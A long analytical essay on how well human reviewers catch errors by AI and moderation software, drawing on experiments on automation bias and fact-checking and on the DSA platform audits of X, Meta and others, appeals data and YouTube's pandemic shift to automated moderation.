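Automation bias can lead a moderator to delete a harmless post because software flagged it, or to overlook a threat because software didn't. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes evidence of both kinds of mistake from aviation and monitoring tasks with older automated systems, and adds that the size of the effect seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

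Carelessness only partly explains why reviewers miss a machine's mistakes. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review in which Parasuraman and Manzey traced over-reliance in aviation, medicine and the military to the way people divide their attention. Busy people look less often at a task that a machine usually gets right, which is usually sensible but means they can miss its errors. Citing the same review, Green (2021) notes in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that this over-reliance persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify.

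People also miss more errors when errors are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues had people search cluttered images for a target object. The searchers missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. Errors in AI text can be nearly as rare. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) found that only 2.5 percent of the sentences in an average AI news summary, about one in 40, contradicted the article, although another 14.7 percent contained something the article didn't confirm. A whole article has more chances to contain an error. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) found invented claims in 41 of 100 published articles that a detector had labelled as AI-generated.

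Time pressure makes people stick more closely to a machine's first suggestion, according to research that Beck and colleagues cite. In their own experiment, participants who took longer missed fewer errors but also rejected more correct figures. The researchers didn't assign people to work fast or slowly, so the slower participants may have differed in other ways.

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a further problem in industrial plants. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave operators the rest, which tend to be the hardest. Operators also lose the routine practice that would have prepared them for those tasks. Content moderation follows the same pattern when software deletes obvious spam and leaves ambiguous threats to people. But moderators still judge hundreds of posts a shift, so the loss of practice may be worse for editors who now rarely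 translate or summarise texts themselves.

### Five errors in a hundred drafts

The share of errors an editor catches isn't enough to judge a review. Suppose an AI writes 100 drafts and five contain an error. An editor who catches 80 percent of the errors lets one through, and an editor who catches 40 percent lets three through.

Editors can also spoil correct text, for example by changing an accurate but surprising number to a more familiar one. An editor who spoils 1 percent of the 95 correct drafts adds about one error, and one who spoils 4 percent adds about four.

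| Errors the editor catches | Correct drafts she spoils | Errors she misses | Errors she adds | Errors in print |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | None | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 80% | 1% | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 80% | 4% | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 40% | 1% | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 40% | 4% | 3 | 4 | 7 |

An editor who catches 80 percent of errors can still leave the newspaper no more accurate than if nobody had read the drafts, because the editor may also introduce errors into correct drafts. Review becomes harder to justify as the AI improves. If only one draft in 100 contained an error, the same editor would have to spoil fewer than about 0.8 percent of the correct drafts for review to improve accuracy.

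The table gives every error equal weight, although some errors matter much more to a newspaper than others. An editor who adds four clumsy phrases but stops one false accusation of fraud has probably done more good than harm.

### What people caught in experiments

The experiment by Beck and colleagues measured how often people missed wrong suggestions and how often they rejected correct ones. Participants checked ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions, each with a suggested figure the researchers wrote themselves. The results cover the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure. People caught about 77 percent of the figures that came from the wrong year or category. One correct figure took specialist knowledge to recognise as correct, and 79 percent of participants rejected it.

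Some participants had to enter the right value whenever they rejected a figure. They rejected fewer figures, so they let more errors through but also overrode fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy hardly changed. If a platform's review screen lets a moderator agree with the software in one click but makes her write a paragraph to overrule it, she will probably overrule it less often. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants also made no meaningful difference.

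Participants who were sceptical of AI were more accurate than those who liked it because they missed fewer errors, although they also rejected more correct figures. More than half of the scored figures were wrong, which favours a suspicious reviewer. In a newsroom where one draft in twenty is wrong, the same suspicion could add more errors than it removes.

Professional journalists miss AI errors too. In *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025), a small case study, journalists used AI to turn articles into scripts for short videos. AI introduced four of the six major errors and five of the eight minor ones, and the journalists didn't catch them before filming. When an editor asked one journalist about the phrase "training railings", the journalist replied, "The AI said it; I thought it was a thing." Many of the errors concerned style or length, such as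 empty dialogue, so they are weak evidence about how often journalists miss factual mistakes.

*ComplLLM* (2026) tested human review in a moderation task. After seeing a verdict from one group of annotators, 232 participants judged whether conversations between people and chatbots were toxic. With that verdict alone, they were right 49.8 percent of the time. Adding a trained model's prediction didn't help (48.2 percent), but adding written cues about what the annotators tended to miss raised accuracy to 60.9 percent. The verdicts came from people rather than a language model, and accuracy meant agreeing with the majority of a larger pool of annotators. Still, the result suggests that cues about likely mistakes help reviewers more than a second opinion does.

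The most encouraging result comes from a study of court cases. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested how well people could check whether cases met the legal requirements for a ruling against a defendant who hasn't responded. Unassisted reviewers did worse than the AI assistant on every requirement. Reviewers who had the assistant's help did at least as well as it did on most requirements and caught most of its mistakes. They followed some wrong advice on cases that unassisted reviewers got right, but they gained more from the correct advice than they lost from the wrong advice.

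### Letting moderators choose when to trust the software

People can also oversee a model by deciding in advance which posts it may handle. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, tested this with 240 online workers who weren't trained moderators. Participants searched through comments and picked at least ten keywords for which the model seemed reliable. The model could report only comments that contained one of those words and that it scored as toxic. A comparison group wrote rules like those of Reddit's AutoModerator, which report every comment containing a chosen word.

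On Wikipedia comments, the kind the model was trained on, the delegation rules were more precise than both the model alone and the manual rules. People could delegate a word as common as "you" because the model was good at telling a personal attack from an ordinary reference. On Reddit comments, which the model was not trained on, delegation was still more precise than the model alone, but not more precise than the manual rules. When Lai and colleagues tried a version of their model on a real subreddit, its moderators asked them to shut it down because it flagged too many harmless comments.

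Writing rules also creates work for moderators. According to Lai and colleagues, Jhaver and colleagues interviewed 16 Reddit moderators and found that AutoModerator made moderation more efficient but also changed the job and could create unnecessary work. Moderators lacked tools to monitor how well their keyword rules performed. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) notes that they often have to review what AutoModerator flags or deletes and deal with complaints about it. *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024) adds that they must keep updating the rules as users change their language, and answer many messages from people the software has wrongly banned. Maintaining AutoModerator may therefore take up much of the time it saves a volunteer team.

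### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Ben Green argues that policies requiring human oversight can make a bad system look safe. He examined 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and manuals on government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some stress that officials may overrule it, and others demand "meaningful" oversight. Green finds little evidence that people can do what these policies expect of them.

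An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone approve the output. Officials who are free to overrule the software often do so badly. For example, US judges frequently override recommendations to release defendants before trial. Other officials trust the software too much. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. None of the policies that demand meaningful oversight defines it. Studies have also found that explaining an algorithm's advice can make people trust it more, even when it is wrong.

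Green's other objection is that when a tool causes harm, human review shifts the blame from the managers who chose the tool to the employee who approved its output. Having a reviewer also lets an agency adopt a tool that it would otherwise have had to fix or reject. Green thinks an agency should improve or stop using an algorithm that it doesn't trust without frequent overrides.

Green writes about governments but says that much of his analysis applies elsewhere. It applies, for example, to the AI Act's labelling exception for reviewed articles. If the reviewer misses most of the errors, readers lose the warning label and gain little from the review.

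There are good objections to the claim that people can't catch a machine's mistakes. Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions that nobody can verify at the time, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, but an editor can compare an AI summary with the original article. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier research which found that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. In the court study, reviewers also caught most mistakes, and Green himself mentions child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

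Another reply is that reviewers do more than correct errors, as Crootof and colleagues' list of purposes shows. That is a reason to keep a person involved, but it doesn't help a company that promised accuracy.

Green's alternative is to make agencies justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that any planned human oversight works, and to let the public review and approve it before use. Applying this to newspapers would be dangerous if it gave the state a say in which tools they may use. But a publisher could run the same test on itself, and a regulator could ask a platform how many errors its reviewers catch without approving each classifier. Green's demand for evidence is more convincing than his pessimism about reviewers, because the later experiments show that reviewers' success depends on the task and on what they see.

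### Is review unnecessary once the model beats people?

Human review can seem pointless if a model makes fewer mistakes than people on average, as Meta says its own do. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, compared how well an AI fact-checker and online workers judged the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini model. The AI was right 87.7 percent of the time and individual workers 75.1 percent. Taking the majority verdict of several workers on each sentence raised the human score to 80.6 percent.

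The researchers also ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how often its answers agreed. On the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence, the AI was right 60.5 percent of the time, compared with 71.3 percent for the workers' majority. When people decided those sentences and the AI decided the rest, overall accuracy rose to 89.3 percent.

These figures also support part of the case against human review. They imply that on the other 1,638 sentences the AI was right about 92 percent of the time and the workers' majority only about 82 percent. Having people decide those sentences too would have made the results worse. An AI's higher average accuracy is therefore a good reason to remove people from many decisions, but not from all of them.

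How much a reviewer adds depends on whether she and the model make mistakes on the same cases. If a model gets 10 posts in 100 wrong, a reviewer who misses 20 percent of those errors leaves two. If the posts that confuse the model also confuse her, and she misses half, she leaves five. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) tested 1,854 US adults and six AI models on choosing which of two posts was more likely to break a policy resembling X's, and found that both responded to difficulty in similar ways. That makes shared mistakes more likely but doesn't prove that they occur. In the fact-checking experiment, people could help because their accuracy fell much less than the AI's on the doubtful sentences.

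Results also differ by language. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) tested hate speech detection on tweets in several languages. In each, full automation would have either removed a lot of harmless content or missed a large share of the hate speech. Even with AI selecting the tweets for review, Arabic needed at least ten times as many moderators as German to reduce users' exposure to hate by a comparable amount, partly because of the volume of posts and partly because of how well the software detected hate in each language. A platform that cuts its reviewers equally in every language would therefore do the most damage in the languages where its software detects hate least reliably.

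A model's accuracy can drop sharply on posts that differ from its training data, such as posts that use new slang or appear in the first hours of a war. Reviewers don't necessarily become more careful when this happens. In an experiment by Chiang and Yin that Lai and colleagues cite, people relied on a model more when the examples differed from its training data, although it performed worse on them.

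Telling a journalist that the software is right 99 percent of the time also doesn't explain why she lost her account. A language model can write her an explanation, and *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) proposes using such explanations to help human experts with hard cases, while software handles the easy ones. But a fluent explanation may be false. Green cites a study in which explanations made people trust an algorithm more, even though the explanations had nothing to do with how it worked. For a serious decision such as closing an account, a person should check the stated reason against the posts and have the power to restore the account if the reason is wrong.

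### Which designs make review better?

Showing reviewers the sources for a claim is one of the best-supported ways to help them. Jain and colleagues tried nine forms of AI help on the doubtful sentences. Workers who saw only the AI's search results and selected quotations were right 73.3 percent of the time, against 69.3 percent for workers without help. They did better than unassisted workers when the AI's own verdict was correct, and no worse when it was wrong. Workers who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better when it was right, but clearly worse than unassisted workers when it was wrong. Combining the AI's confident verdicts with the majority view of workers who saw the evidence raised overall accuracy to 91.3 percent.

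As the workers gained practice, their unassisted accuracy on all the sentences rose from 75.1 to 82.7 percent, and the evidence stopped helping them. Adding the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made the practised workers less accurate than they were with no help. Experienced editors may resemble them more than the beginners. A newsroom could still put the source beside each claim to save the editor a search, but it should hide the AI's verdict until she has reached her own.

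Blind second review applies the same idea to a whole decision by having another person judge the case without seeing what the software or the first reviewer decided. In research that *Trusting the Tool* summarises, people relied less on an AI when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) shows why agreement between reviewers can mislead. Reviewers of AI-generated adverts accepted 75 percent of an AI's findings that the product looked wrong, although only 46 percent of its findings had matched labels from people who couldn't see them. The AI's findings also brought the reviewers' marking rates closer together, with one marking 59 percent of scenes and the others 64 percent. The study can't show how much of this was over-trust, but a platform that measures quality by how often two moderators agree should make sure they haven't both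 seen the same score.

Blind review roughly doubles the work, so it makes most sense for serious decisions. A newsroom can also use it for small parts of an article. For example, a colleague who speaks the source language could translate a key quotation before seeing the AI's version.

Managers can plant test errors to find out what reviewers miss. Airports do this by projecting images of weapons into X-ray scans and recording whether screeners notice. Planting errors also makes them less rare, and Wolfe's group later found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people miss fewer rare targets afterwards. Beck and colleagues found no such benefit from errors alone. Participants who started with three wrong figures did no better later than those who started with three correct ones. Feedback may explain the difference, but nobody seems to have tested this on editors who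 check AI drafts.

Planted errors must never reach readers, and a small number of them gives only a rough estimate of an editor's catch rate. An editor who catches 16 out of 20, or 80 percent, could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from about 56 to 94 percent. The errors should include mistranslations and misapplied rules as well as wrong digits, because people catch wrong digits far more easily.

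Random sampling finds mistakes that nobody flagged. In the hate speech study, about half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2 percent that the software scored highest, and the rest were spread across the other 96.8 percent. Sampling is useful because it shows the platform which rules and languages its software handles badly, provided that the people who label the sample can't see the software's scores. It corrects few posts directly, since most of those it picks are harmless.

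Slower queues for hard cases would give reviewers more time where they are most useful. The fact-checking experiment supports sending doubtful cases to people, but it didn't test whether more time would have improved their answers. A team that spends one minute on each of 2,000 posts needs about 33 hours. Spending ten minutes on each of the hardest 200 would raise that to about 63 hours, unless software decides more of the easy ones. A threat could also stay online longer while it waits for review, so the platform might stop recommending doubtful posts until someone has checked them.

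## What have the required audits of platforms found?

Auditors have found that the largest platforms meet most of their duties under the DSA. The most common failure is telling people too late, or too little, about a decision. In the second yearly round, published in late 2025, 79 percent of opinions on individual duties were positive. No auditor gave a negative opinion on the rule that qualified staff must supervise decisions on users' complaints, but the published tests show little about whether those staff decide correctly.

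### Who hires the auditor

Article 37 of the DSA requires every very large platform and search engine to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The company chooses its own auditor. To protect the auditor's independence, the DSA bans fees that depend on the result, limits what else the auditor may sell the company, and requires the company to change auditors after ten years in a row.

Platforms hired three of the big accounting firms, EY, KPMG and Deloitte, for 17 of the first 19 audits. Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* lists EY as the first auditor of Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, KPMG as TikTok's and Deloitte as LinkedIn's. X hired FTI Consulting, a business consultancy.

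The auditor gives an opinion on each duty that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. A single negative opinion makes the overall verdict negative, so a platform that meets 70 duties and fails one gets the same verdict as one that fails 30. The opinions on individual duties are therefore much more useful than the overall verdict.

The auditor must recommend improvements wherever an opinion isn't fully positive. The platform then has a month to adopt them or explain in writing why it won't. It must also publish the audit report, though it may black out confidential parts. A negative opinion carries no penalty in itself, because only regulators can impose fines. The European Commission can fine a platform for breaching any of these duties. The national regulator where the platform is based can also enforce the duties that smaller platforms share, such as handling complaints, if the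 Commission hasn't opened proceedings.

### Testing a procedure and testing its results

In auditing, a "control" is a procedure that a company relies on to follow a rule. For complaints, the control might be software that keeps a case open until a trained employee enters a decision. Auditors can test whether that control exists and works. They can also do substantive testing, which means examining details such as the records of individual cases.

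Neither method necessarily shows whether employees decide complaints correctly. If trained staff decided 10,000 complaints and got 2,000 wrong, the platform would still pass both tests. The control works because an employee entered every decision, and an auditor who opens 300 case files will find an employee's name in each. The mistakes would appear only if independent experts decided the 300 cases again without seeing the platform's answers. They would disagree with about 60 decisions, and the auditor could then estimate the error rate at roughly 16 to 25 percent.

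### The second round

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the reports on 21 platforms and two search engines. KPMG sells these audits, so it has an interest in making them look worthwhile. But the analysis mostly counts audit opinions that the platforms have published, so anyone can check the count.

Across all duties, 79 percent of opinions were positive, 15 percent positive with comments and 6 percent negative. A year earlier, the shares were 72, 17 and 11 percent. Even so, 19 of the 23 services received a negative overall verdict, and only Stripchat, a pornographic webcam site, received a fully positive one.

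The improvement is probably real but hard to measure, because four services joined in the second round and two of the original 19 changed auditors. The percentages also leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion. Wikipedia went from no negative opinions to the highest share of any service. This may be partly because its auditor gave one opinion per article of the law, which KPMG applied to every duty within that article.

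The results differ widely among the duties that matter most for human review. These are the percentages in KPMG's charts, which don't always add up to 100 because of rounding:

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforce the rules diligently and fairly, 14(4) | 74 | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| Publish a moderation report, 15(1) | 43 | 30 | 22 | 4 |
| Tell people what happened to their report, 16(5) | 19 | 19 | 43 | 19 |
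| Process those reports diligently, 16(6) | 38 | 29 | 14 | 19 |
| Give users a statement of reasons, 17(1) | 62 | 19 | 5 | 14 |
| Handle complaints properly, 20(4) | 71 | 10 | 14 | 5 |
| Tell complainants the outcome, 20(5) | 57 | 19 | 24 | 0 |
| Have qualified staff supervise complaints, 20(6) | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Report staff and accuracy by language, 42(2) | 43 | 33 | 14 | 10 |

The worst result was for Article 16(5), which requires platforms to tell people who report illegal content what they decided and how to challenge it. The share of negative opinions rose from 15 to 43 percent in a year. Negative opinions on telling complainants the outcome also rose, from 15 to 24 percent. These communication failures also affect human review, because someone who never learns that a platform rejected her report, or that she can challenge the rejection, is unlikely to ask for a person to look at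 it again.

The share of negative audit opinions on statements of reasons fell from 26 to 5 percent, but auditors still found many notices that lacked information on automation, the legal basis or the user's options for appeal. A platform can evidently receive a "positive with comments" opinion despite omitting information that matters a good deal to users.

### What does 90 percent for human supervision prove?

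KPMG's text doesn't discuss the result for Article 20(6), but the labels on its chart can only mean that 19 of the 21 platforms (90 percent) received positive opinions, two (10 percent) received positive opinions with comments, and none received negative opinions.

*X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report*, the platform's second audit, covers August 2024 to June 2025 and gives a positive opinion on Article 20(6). To test compliance, the accounting firm BDO first asked someone at X, who said that qualified staff supervised decisions on complaints and that X didn't leave them to automation alone. BDO then inspected records from X's complaints system and concluded that a qualified member of staff had taken each decision.

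The public version of X's report blacks out the description of those records, including any sample size. Readers can't tell how many complaints BDO looked at, how it chose them, or how it established that the staff were qualified. BDO doesn't report checking whether the decisions were right or how long anyone spent on them, although it had rated the inherent risk of breaking this rule as high.

BDO did assess what Article 20(6) covers, which is who takes part in a decision, not whether the decision is correct. The quality of decisions falls under Article 20(4), which requires platforms to handle complaints diligently and reverse mistakes. Under that provision, BDO checked that X had recorded its grounds for reversing decisions, restored the content on time and told the user. These checks cover only complaints that succeeded, so they would not detect a complaint that X wrongly rejected.

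According to KPMG, late answers were also the main reason auditors gave negative opinions on complaint handling at other platforms. An auditor can tell from timestamps that an answer was too late, but needs someone who knows the language and the rules to tell whether it was wrong.

The 90 percent figure may also combine results from auditors who applied different standards. The wording of Article 20(6) is disputed, and a platform could claim to comply either by having a person decide each complaint or by having experts supervise software that decides many of them. BDO checked whether a person had made each decision it inspected. KPMG doesn't break the results down by the auditors' interpretation, so the figure can't be used to determine how many platforms have a person decide every complaint.

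The result is good evidence that platforms could show their auditors that qualified people were involved to some degree, but it provides no evidence that reviewers had enough time or made good decisions.

### X and its two auditors

X's first auditor, FTI, was more critical. The *Independent Audit*, which covers the year to August 2024, found that X used human review but didn't clearly explain in its terms of service how that review worked. X also gave too little detail about the accuracy of its automated tools and the safeguards around them. It appeared to treat accounts with many followers or "verified" status differently when they broke the rules. FTI could not gather enough evidence to judge whether X handled reports of illegal content diligently and objectively.

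FTI also gave negative opinions on how X assessed and reduced the risks its service poses to society, a duty that covers its moderation systems. According to Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, it was the only auditor to do so in the first round. FTI found, among other failures, that X had not considered whether its policy of leaving borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people might create risks as well as reduce them.

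X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these risk duties. It argued that the law was unclear, that the Commission was still investigating, and that the Commission might disagree with FTI. X hired BDO for the second round of audits.

BDO did not give X a negative opinion on any duty. Of the 75 duties it listed, BDO tested 51 and gave them positive opinions, with or without comments. For another 14, X reported that no relevant case had arisen, so BDO assessed only the design of the procedures. BDO reached no conclusion on the remaining ten because the Commission was investigating them. These ten included the handling of reports of illegal content and most of the risk duties on which FTI had strongly criticized X.

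BDO still gave X a negative overall verdict because it couldn't test those ten duties. EY faced the same problem with Facebook and Instagram and gave no overall verdict. Anyone who compares only the overall verdicts would think X had done worse than Meta's platforms.

The two audits of X differ most clearly on Article 14(4), which requires fair enforcement. FTI found that X treated accounts inconsistently. A year later, BDO gave a positive opinion, after defining diligent, objective and proportionate enforcement as enforcement "in accordance with X's policies". The two steps BDO lists for checking this duty are asking someone at X and reading X's published rules. X may have stopped favouring large accounts in the meantime, but neither step would show whether it had.

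Some of BDO's other opinions are equally hard to interpret. It wrote that X "partially complied" with the duty to explain its moderation in its terms, but still gave a positive opinion, which may be a drafting mistake. It also found that X had suspended no users under the DSA's rule on people who frequently post manifestly illegal content. BDO took this to mean there were no cases to test and gave a positive opinion with comments. It doesn't report checking whether X should have suspended anyone.

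Albert argues that X replaced an inconvenient auditor with BDO, which it could expect to stay silent about duties under investigation because BDO belongs to an industry group that recommends such silence. The timing supports him, but he offers no direct evidence of X's motives. Changing auditors doesn't always lead to a gentler audit. AliExpress, the only other platform to change auditors after the first round, started with KPMG, and its third-round auditor, FTI, criticised it sharply.

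The law lets a platform drop a critical auditor without explaining why. Even if X had ordinary reasons for dropping FTI, other auditors can see that FTI lost the client after one critical report.

### Missing figures on accuracy by language

Fewer than half of the platforms received a clean positive opinion on Article 42(2), which covers moderation staff and the accuracy of automated tools in each official EU language. Three received a negative opinion, and seven received a positive opinion with comments. KPMG reports that some platforms hadn't published accuracy figures for each language.

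Auditors found similar gaps in the more general moderation reports. Some had no indicators of accuracy or error for automated tools, and some contained numbers that didn't match the company's internal data. Wrong numbers are arguably worse than missing ones because readers can't see the error.

Negative opinions on Article 42(2) fell from 31 to 14 percent between the first two rounds, so more platforms now publish figures, though these aren't necessarily informative. BDO gave X a positive opinion after reading X's report and confirming that it contained accuracy indicators for every official language. BDO doesn't describe recalculating any of the indicators or testing the software in any language. If X still infers errors from users' complaints, its software can look accurate in Maltese just because few Maltese speakers complain.

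### Who decides what "timely" means?

The DSA uses many terms that need interpretation, such as "timely", "frequently" and "without undue delay", and auditors often let the platform interpret them. EY's contract with Meta excluded legal interpretation, and Holznagel found that EY never gave its own reading of a duty in the Facebook audit or called Meta's reading insufficient. He points out that an auditor who works this way checks whether the platform follows its own interpretation of the law.

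The platforms' definitions can be generous. Facebook defined timely handling of a complaint as 72 hours, which seems reasonable, but its suspensions for "frequently" posting manifestly illegal content started at seven violations in a year, when the user lost access in the relevant country for 24 hours. X allowed itself seven days to confirm receipt of a report of illegal content, although the confirmation is automatic.

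Auditors have a partial defence, because the Commission's detailed rules on audits require them to base their criteria on information from the platform, including its own benchmarks. The DSA also doesn't define "timely" in hours, and an auditor who invented a number might be wrong. Holznagel replies that the rules let auditors borrow a platform's way of measuring, such as counting hours, without accepting its view of how many hours are acceptable. His reading is better, because Article 37 requires auditors to assess compliance with the law. He also expects auditors to disagree about what the law means, and thinks this would help regulators and courts settle the question.

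Publishing the definitions is still useful. Without the audits, outsiders would not know that Facebook had chosen seven violations, and they can now argue for three instead.

Auditors were similarly cautious about risk assessments. A platform must assess risks before it introduces a feature that is likely to have a critical effect on them. Albert found at least three first-round audits that recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this. Those recommendations left open the harder question of whether a particular change should already have led to an assessment. A clearer policy would not settle, for example, whether Meta's replacement of human reviewers with language models required an assessment.

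### Silence where the Commission is investigating

Many auditors give no opinion on a duty that the Commission is already investigating. In the first round, EY left out 14 of Facebook's duties, half of which concerned moderation, including reports of illegal content, statements of reasons and access to the complaints system. The European Contact Group, an industry body whose members include EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, advises auditors to withhold conclusions in many such cases.

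The audit firms argue that the Commission may hold evidence they haven't seen that could change their opinion. Albert suspects they also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. That fear has some basis. In the first audit of X, FTI found that the company properly told people what had happened to their reports, but the Commission has opened proceedings against X over that same duty.

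Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that allows auditors to skip a duty for this reason. EY wrote that Meta had cooperated fully, so it could have given an opinion on the evidence it had. An auditor can never be sure that nobody else knows more, and the Commission could open an investigation the day after any audit ends. FTI's approach was better because it examined the duties and stated that its findings didn't prejudge the Commission's decision.

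The third round, which platforms began to publish in late November 2026, has the same gaps. Many auditors again declined to judge areas under investigation, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). KPMG did not assess TikTok's tools for reporting illegal content, its transparency duties or its protection of minors, because regulators in Brussels or Dublin were investigating them. Deloitte excluded seven areas from its audit of the online shop Shein, saying that the details of the Commission's proceedings were confidential.

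FTI again gave the sharpest judgements. It rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, and rejected the company's argument that checking ages across the whole site would drive users to less safe alternatives. AliExpress had rated the risk of fraud on its site as "very low". FTI concluded that the company had not shown its measures against illegal, unsafe and suspected counterfeit products were effective enough.

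Scott and Jahangir's overview can't show whether notices to users have improved since the second round, because some platforms have not yet published their third-round documents and the overview doesn't count audit opinions separately for each duty. Comparisons over time are also becoming harder, because Meta merged its risk assessments for Facebook and Instagram into one document and changed how it ranks risks, and several other companies changed their scoring.

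Commission investigations could in principle fill the gaps that auditors leave. By January 2026 the Commission had sent companies 58 formal requests for information under the DSA, and 15 of them had led to investigations. Content moderation ranked only sixth among the nine subjects of those requests, according to KPMG. An investigation can also last for years, during which the public gets neither an auditor's opinion nor a Commission decision.

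### Can accountants audit a classifier?

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examines how the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok assessed recommendations and advertising. It does not cover moderation. The study found that auditors tested the same duties in very different ways and with little technical depth. They had followed a general standard for checks other than financial audits, whose main techniques come from accounting, including reading documents, interviewing staff and watching a procedure once.

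These techniques suit a system that stays the same until someone deliberately changes it. An invoice approval process that works in March will probably still work in June. But a classifier can become less accurate even if no one at the platform changes it, because users' posts change. An auditor who reads its documentation therefore learns little about the mistakes it will make a few months later.

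The auditors acknowledge part of this problem. In its YouTube audit, EY declined to give any assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", and noted that algorithms may repeat errors or fail to work as intended. KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements in their audits of TikTok and LinkedIn. The auditors are being honest, but Holznagel reasonably sees the weaknesses they disclosed as a reason to examine the systems more closely.

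A platform's documents can also be wrong about its own software. Solarova and colleagues cite research in which TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34 percent of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who checked only whether TikTok offers explanations would have missed the error.

They propose creating test accounts, having them behave like different kinds of users, and recording how the platform responds. For moderation, an auditor could report illegal posts in several languages and see how the platform handles the reports. Holznagel notes that testers did this under Germany's earlier law on online hate speech. Testing what a classifier removes is harder, because auditors shouldn't publish threats or abuse to see whether the software catches them. They would probably need to run test posts through a copy of the system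 that the public can't see.

Standard methods would make audits easier to compare, but Solarova and colleagues warn that rigid ones could become outdated as platforms change. A sensible compromise would be to require every auditor to measure certain results, such as the accuracy of decisions on complaints, and let each add tests suited to the platform.

Measuring that accuracy would not be very expensive. If an auditor had independent experts re-decide 300 complaints in each of the EU's 24 official languages, at ten minutes per complaint, the work would take 1,200 hours, or less than one person's working year. Finding qualified people for every language would be harder than paying them, and some platforms might not receive 300 complaints a year in Maltese or Irish.

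Other proposals would change who does the audit, either by requiring platforms to switch firms more often or by giving the work to a publicly funded body. Both would make auditors less dependent on keeping a client happy, though frequent switching would also make it easier for a platform to get rid of a critical auditor after a year or two. X's experience suggests a more modest rule that would require a platform that drops its auditor early to explain why to the Commission. Changing the tests matters more than changing the auditor, because even a fully independent auditor who only questioned staff and read policies would not find out how often reviewers are wrong. The Commission could start by telling auditors that they may not skip duties under investigation and must state what they think each duty requires.

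## What do appeals and outside tests show about platform errors?

Appeals show that platforms make many mistakes, but not how often they make them, because most users never contest anything. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that in the DSA's first two years, platforms reversed nearly 50 million moderation decisions after users complained, or 30 percent of the decisions users contested. Outside tests cover far fewer cases, but the testers choose the cases themselves instead of waiting for users to complain.

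### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

In a hypothetical example, a platform removes 100,000 posts, 10,000 of them wrongly. Of the users whose posts were wrongly removed, 20 percent appeal, compared with 2 percent of the others, so the platform receives 2,000 justified appeals and 1,800 unjustified ones. If its reviewers never make a mistake, they overturn 53 percent of the appealed decisions, even though only 10 percent of all removals were wrong. The other 8,000 wrong removals stand because nobody appealed them.

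If the reviewers recognise only half of the mistakes they see, they overturn 1,000 decisions and the overturn rate falls to 26 percent. The platform looks better, although 9,000 wrong removals now stand.

| Invented scenario | Appeals | Overturned | Overturn rate | Wrong removals that stand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 wrong removals, perfect reviewers | 3,800 | 2,000 | 53% | 8,000 |
| Reviewers spot only half the mistakes | 3,800 | 1,000 | 26% | 9,000 |
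| 5,000 wrong removals, perfect reviewers | 2,900 | 1,000 | 34% | 4,000 |
| 10,000 wrong removals, perfect reviewers, more weak appeals | 11,000 | 2,000 | 18% | 8,000 |

In this example, having worse reviewers lowers the platform's overturn rate more than halving its mistakes does. In the last row, 10 percent of users with weak cases appeal, perhaps because the platform has made appealing easier. The rate drops to 18 percent, though the platform's accuracy has not changed.

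The design of the appeals system also affects the rate, because if users can't find the appeals form or use it properly, the platform may reject good cases or never receive them. The European Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's system for challenging decisions breaks the DSA, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*.

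The 50 million reversals are most useful as a rough minimum for the number of mistakes. The minimum is rough because a reviewer may restore a post after the user supplies context that nobody had before. The 30 percent figure combines companies with very different rules and users. To interpret one company's overturn rate, outsiders would need to know what share of affected users appealed and have independent experts re-examine a sample of the appeals the company rejected.

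### What happened when YouTube reduced human review

YouTube's heavier reliance on software during the pandemic is the closest thing to a natural experiment. The company removed about 6.1 million videos in the first quarter of 2020 and 11.4 million in the second. YouTube reported that appeals doubled and that the share of appealed videos it reinstated rose from 25 to 50 percent.

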